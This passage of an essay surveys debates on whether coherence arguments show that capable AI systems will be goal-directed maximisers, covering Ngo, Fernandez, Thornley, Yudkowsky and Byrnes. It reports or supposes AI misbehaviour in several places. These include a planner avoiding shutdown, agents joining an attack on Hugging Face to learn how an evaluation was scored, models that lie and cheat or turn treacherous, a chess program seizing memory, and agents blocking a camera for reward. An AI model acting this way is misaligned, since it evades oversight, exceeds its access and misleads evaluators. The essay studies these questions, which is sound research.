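Ngo thought the deeper problem with Grace's argument was that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have coherent internal preferences. He compared utility to the health points in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about games in which having more points is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should assign such numbers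 when deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that the numbers might help with that decision, but said they wouldn't help with designing an artificial liver, which requires knowing about cells and tissues. He thought that designing an AI system similarly requires knowing about its concepts and desires, and that talk of utility hides how little we know about them.

Ngo's objection is strongest for systems whose inner workings we can't interpret. Grace's own attempt to define a preference is partly behavioural, since it depends on whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. We can say more precisely what an internal conflict would be for a program like MuZero, which calculates a score for each position.

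### Being best described as a maximiser

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that we can model anything as an expected-utility maximiser, but thinks the important question is when we should. He proposes that a system seems goal-directed to you if this model is your best way of predicting it. The model may be best because it saves you time, or because it lets you write a shorter program that makes the same predictions. He expects most systems more intelligent than you to be easiest to predict this way.

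Shah replied that many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as having goals, and asked whether they should worry that the laptops will take over the world. This objection works against the version about saving time, because that version depends on what the observer knows about computers. It works less well against the version about short programs, but even that version covers mice, which are not dangerous, so it needs a further claim about how capable a system is. One commenter suggested that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser.

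Another commenter doubted that the definition would help with a new AI design. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of the system, we would have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could probably see directly whether it would deceive us.

Fernandez also considered describing the twitching robot's utility function without mentioning its twitches. Suppose we give a planner a complete description of the world the twitches lead to and ask it to produce that world. More computing power would help the planner work out which twitches are needed, and the planner would have to avoid being switched off too soon. The robot needs no extra computing power, because it already twitches correctly. So whether the same utility function gives a machine a reason to gather resources can depend on whether the machine has to search for the right actions.

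Step 4 requires that intelligent systems are usually best modelled as maximisers, and Fernandez left the argument for that to another essay.

### Policies too large to build

The co-author who corrected Shah's construction had another reason for expecting intelligent systems to have goals. Most policies are effectively random, and a machine could follow one only by looking up its actions in an enormous table. If a robot receives one signal per second and each signal has two possible values, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible histories after five minutes. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody will build a robot that follows a random table of this size, so any robot people build must have a policy with a much shorter description.

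This rules out nearly all policies, but some that remain have nothing to do with goals. Shah replied that people could easily build the twitching robot. A robot that always turns left is even simpler, and so is a chess program's rule of playing the first legal move in alphabetical order.

The co-author also mentioned Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that seems to understand mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be harder to build than one that adds correctly, because the mistake would have to coexist with everything else it knows about numbers. An agent that behaves incoherently might be hard to build for the same reason. Shah thought this showed only that an AI system's beliefs would be consistent, not that it has a goal.

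We could strengthen the argument by considering only machines that are both small and very capable, but the conclusion would then depend on what "capable" means. If it means being good at bringing about results in many situations, the machine is goal-directed almost by definition. If it means being good at answering questions, a short program might be capable without pursuing anything beyond its next answer.

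### Whether any theorem supports the earlier steps

Thornley objects to step 2. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reviews the results that people cite and finds none which states that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent is representable as maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies the axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
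| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can accept bets that together guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

Money pumps connect the axioms to dominated strategies, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses, so they are arguments and not theorems. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so the case for all four axioms depends on defending completeness.

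Thornley's agent has gaps in its preferences, so it violates completeness. It could escape a money pump by planning to refuse the second swap. Thornley generalises this into a rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

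One critic replied that Thornley's title was wrong and that his case against completeness needed to be stronger. Others said they used "coherence theorem" for any theorem relevant to whether agents are coherent. Thornley accepted this usage but pointed out that theorems in this looser sense still don't establish step 2.

Shah holds that every agent maximises some utility function, while Thornley thinks that advanced agents may not maximise any. They differ because they count different things as outcomes, and the argument needs further support on either definition. If an outcome is only a number of paperclips and a time of shutdown, an agent can fail to maximise any utility function over outcomes. Step 3 is then a substantive claim, but no theorem proves it. If outcomes are whole histories, step 3 is true of every agent, so it doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

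### Training as the missing premise

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky added a comment to Shah's essay, arguing that Shah had missed how the argument works. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pays a cent for each swap, loses three cents each cycle. Almost any training that grades an AI system on later outcomes will grade this strategy poorly. Someone could always say that the agent has an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky answered that training would remove such preferences, as evolution has largely removed them from animals.

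Suppose that in each training run an agent starts with 100 cents and one piece of fruit, has time to complete the circle of trades ten times, and receives a reward equal to the number of cents it has left. An agent that trades in a circle finishes with 70 cents and one that keeps its fruit finishes with 100, so training favours keeping the fruit.

In the longest reply, a commenter divided the argument into two parts: that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason yet to be given, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. The commenter took Shah to be saying that the argument needs both parts, since an agent might be extremely good at satisfying a desire to act at random and never plan ahead. The commenter accepted that training on outcomes could supply the first part and that developers already train AI systems this way, but thought Yudkowsky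 had tended to assume the first part in his earlier writing without defending it.

Another participant thought Shah's title was false and had misled many people, because the term "coherence arguments" covers many arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training. The first commenter replied that a prediction about how developers will train AI is a different kind of claim from a theorem about preferences.

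A small change to the fruit example supports keeping the two apart. Suppose the developers reward the agent for each trade, as a firm might pay a broker on commission. Training would then favour the agent that trades in circles, even though only the reward has changed and the theorem is the same. Training also puts no pressure on preferences that never affect the reward, so an agent could keep preferring circular trades in situations that training doesn't cover.

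Yudkowsky cited a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as support. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored. Yudkowsky thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

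The incident is good evidence that current training can produce agents that work towards a result over many steps. It can't show that intelligence leads to goals without such training, because there were no equally capable agents trained another way for comparison. It also doesn't show what the agents wanted. Learning how the evaluation worked would help an agent that cared only about its score that day, one that cared about its scores for years to come, or one that wanted to know what the task required.

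The same discussion considered whether competition could make up for missing goals. One commenter imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care how much money they make and would rather push prices to numbers they find funny, like 69 and 666. Their market would be full of easy profits. Another replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade coherently. If a share is worth 50 and the teenagers push it to 69, someone who sells it to them gains 19. But this requires at least one trader who wants money, and it works only because the others lose their influence when their money runs out. The first commenter answered that whether AI systems will care about outcomes in this way is the question in dispute.

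Byrnes gives three reasons to expect AI systems that care ruthlessly about consequences: competition between systems, competition inside a single system, and training. He thinks all three support this expectation but none proves it. An early commenter on Shah's essay had suggested something like the second reason, that if part of a system has goals, that part will tend to get rid of the rest. Shah replied that a theorem showing this would need assumptions about the rest of the system. Byrnes considers training the strongest reason, but he says it applies imperfectly to today's language models and applied even less to earlier ones.

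Training on results might also lead a system to gather resources without any internal desire for them. One commenter on Shah's essay observed that chess programs became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the same computer. Another described how a chess program might learn to do so. Suppose a neural network controls how widely the program searches. If a very wide search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system may close other programs. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wide search, even though the program has no information about what else was running. The first commenter replied that a programmer could prevent this by limiting the program's memory, and that thinking of this fix would require knowledge of operating systems rather than utility theory.

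### Does training on results make models care about results?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that language models get most of their abilities from imitating people. He contrasts this with an observer who has no social instincts and sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if he already wants some. In the first stage of training, which is predicting text, a language model learns to produce whatever people would write in the same situation, whether or not it has any desires.

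To illustrate how much this first stage contributes, he uses made-up figures for a model's chance of proving a difficult theorem. Each bit here doubles the chance.

| After this stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from people's or AI systems' ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

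On these figures, predicting text supplies about 95% of the total. Byrnes puts the share at 99% and concludes that the later stages mainly select among behaviours the model has already learned. But a small number of bits can matter a lot. The last stage makes a correct proof 30 times as likely, and it could also make a trick that passes the check 30 times as likely.

Byrnes fears that training will make a model more treacherous. Suppose that after the first stage, 60% of its possible behaviours are consistently nice, 6% are nice only until there is a chance to betray someone, and the other 34% are rude or incoherent. Training on people's ratings can remove the last group but can't separate the first two, which look the same to the raters, so their shares rise to about 91% and 9%. Training on checked results then favours whatever succeeds. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share,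 though he thinks developers could limit the increase by fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating.

Byrnes argues for this claim but does not measure it. He relies partly on his general view of reinforcement learning and partly on reports from heavy users that newer models, trained more on checked results, lie and cheat more than older ones. Even if the reports are right, they have more than one possible explanation. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he discusses two for o3, an OpenAI model. It may have got some answers right during training by cheating, so that training rewarded cheating. Or the training may have prevented cheating but still pushed the model towards ruthless consequentialism, which led it to lie and cheat once people were using it. He offers the second explanation only as a possibility, and only that one would mean that training on results, without rewarding cheating,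 had made a model care more about results.

Farquhar and colleagues' grid with the camera allows a more controlled comparison. Agents usually blocked the camera if later results counted in their training, and never did if they were trained one step at a time with perfect approval. An agent might have learned to block the camera because that leads to more reward, or it might have learned only a habit of pushing a box to a certain square. An experimenter could find out which by moving the camera after training. An agent with the habit would still push the box to the old square, whereas one that pursued the reward would try to block the camera in its new position.
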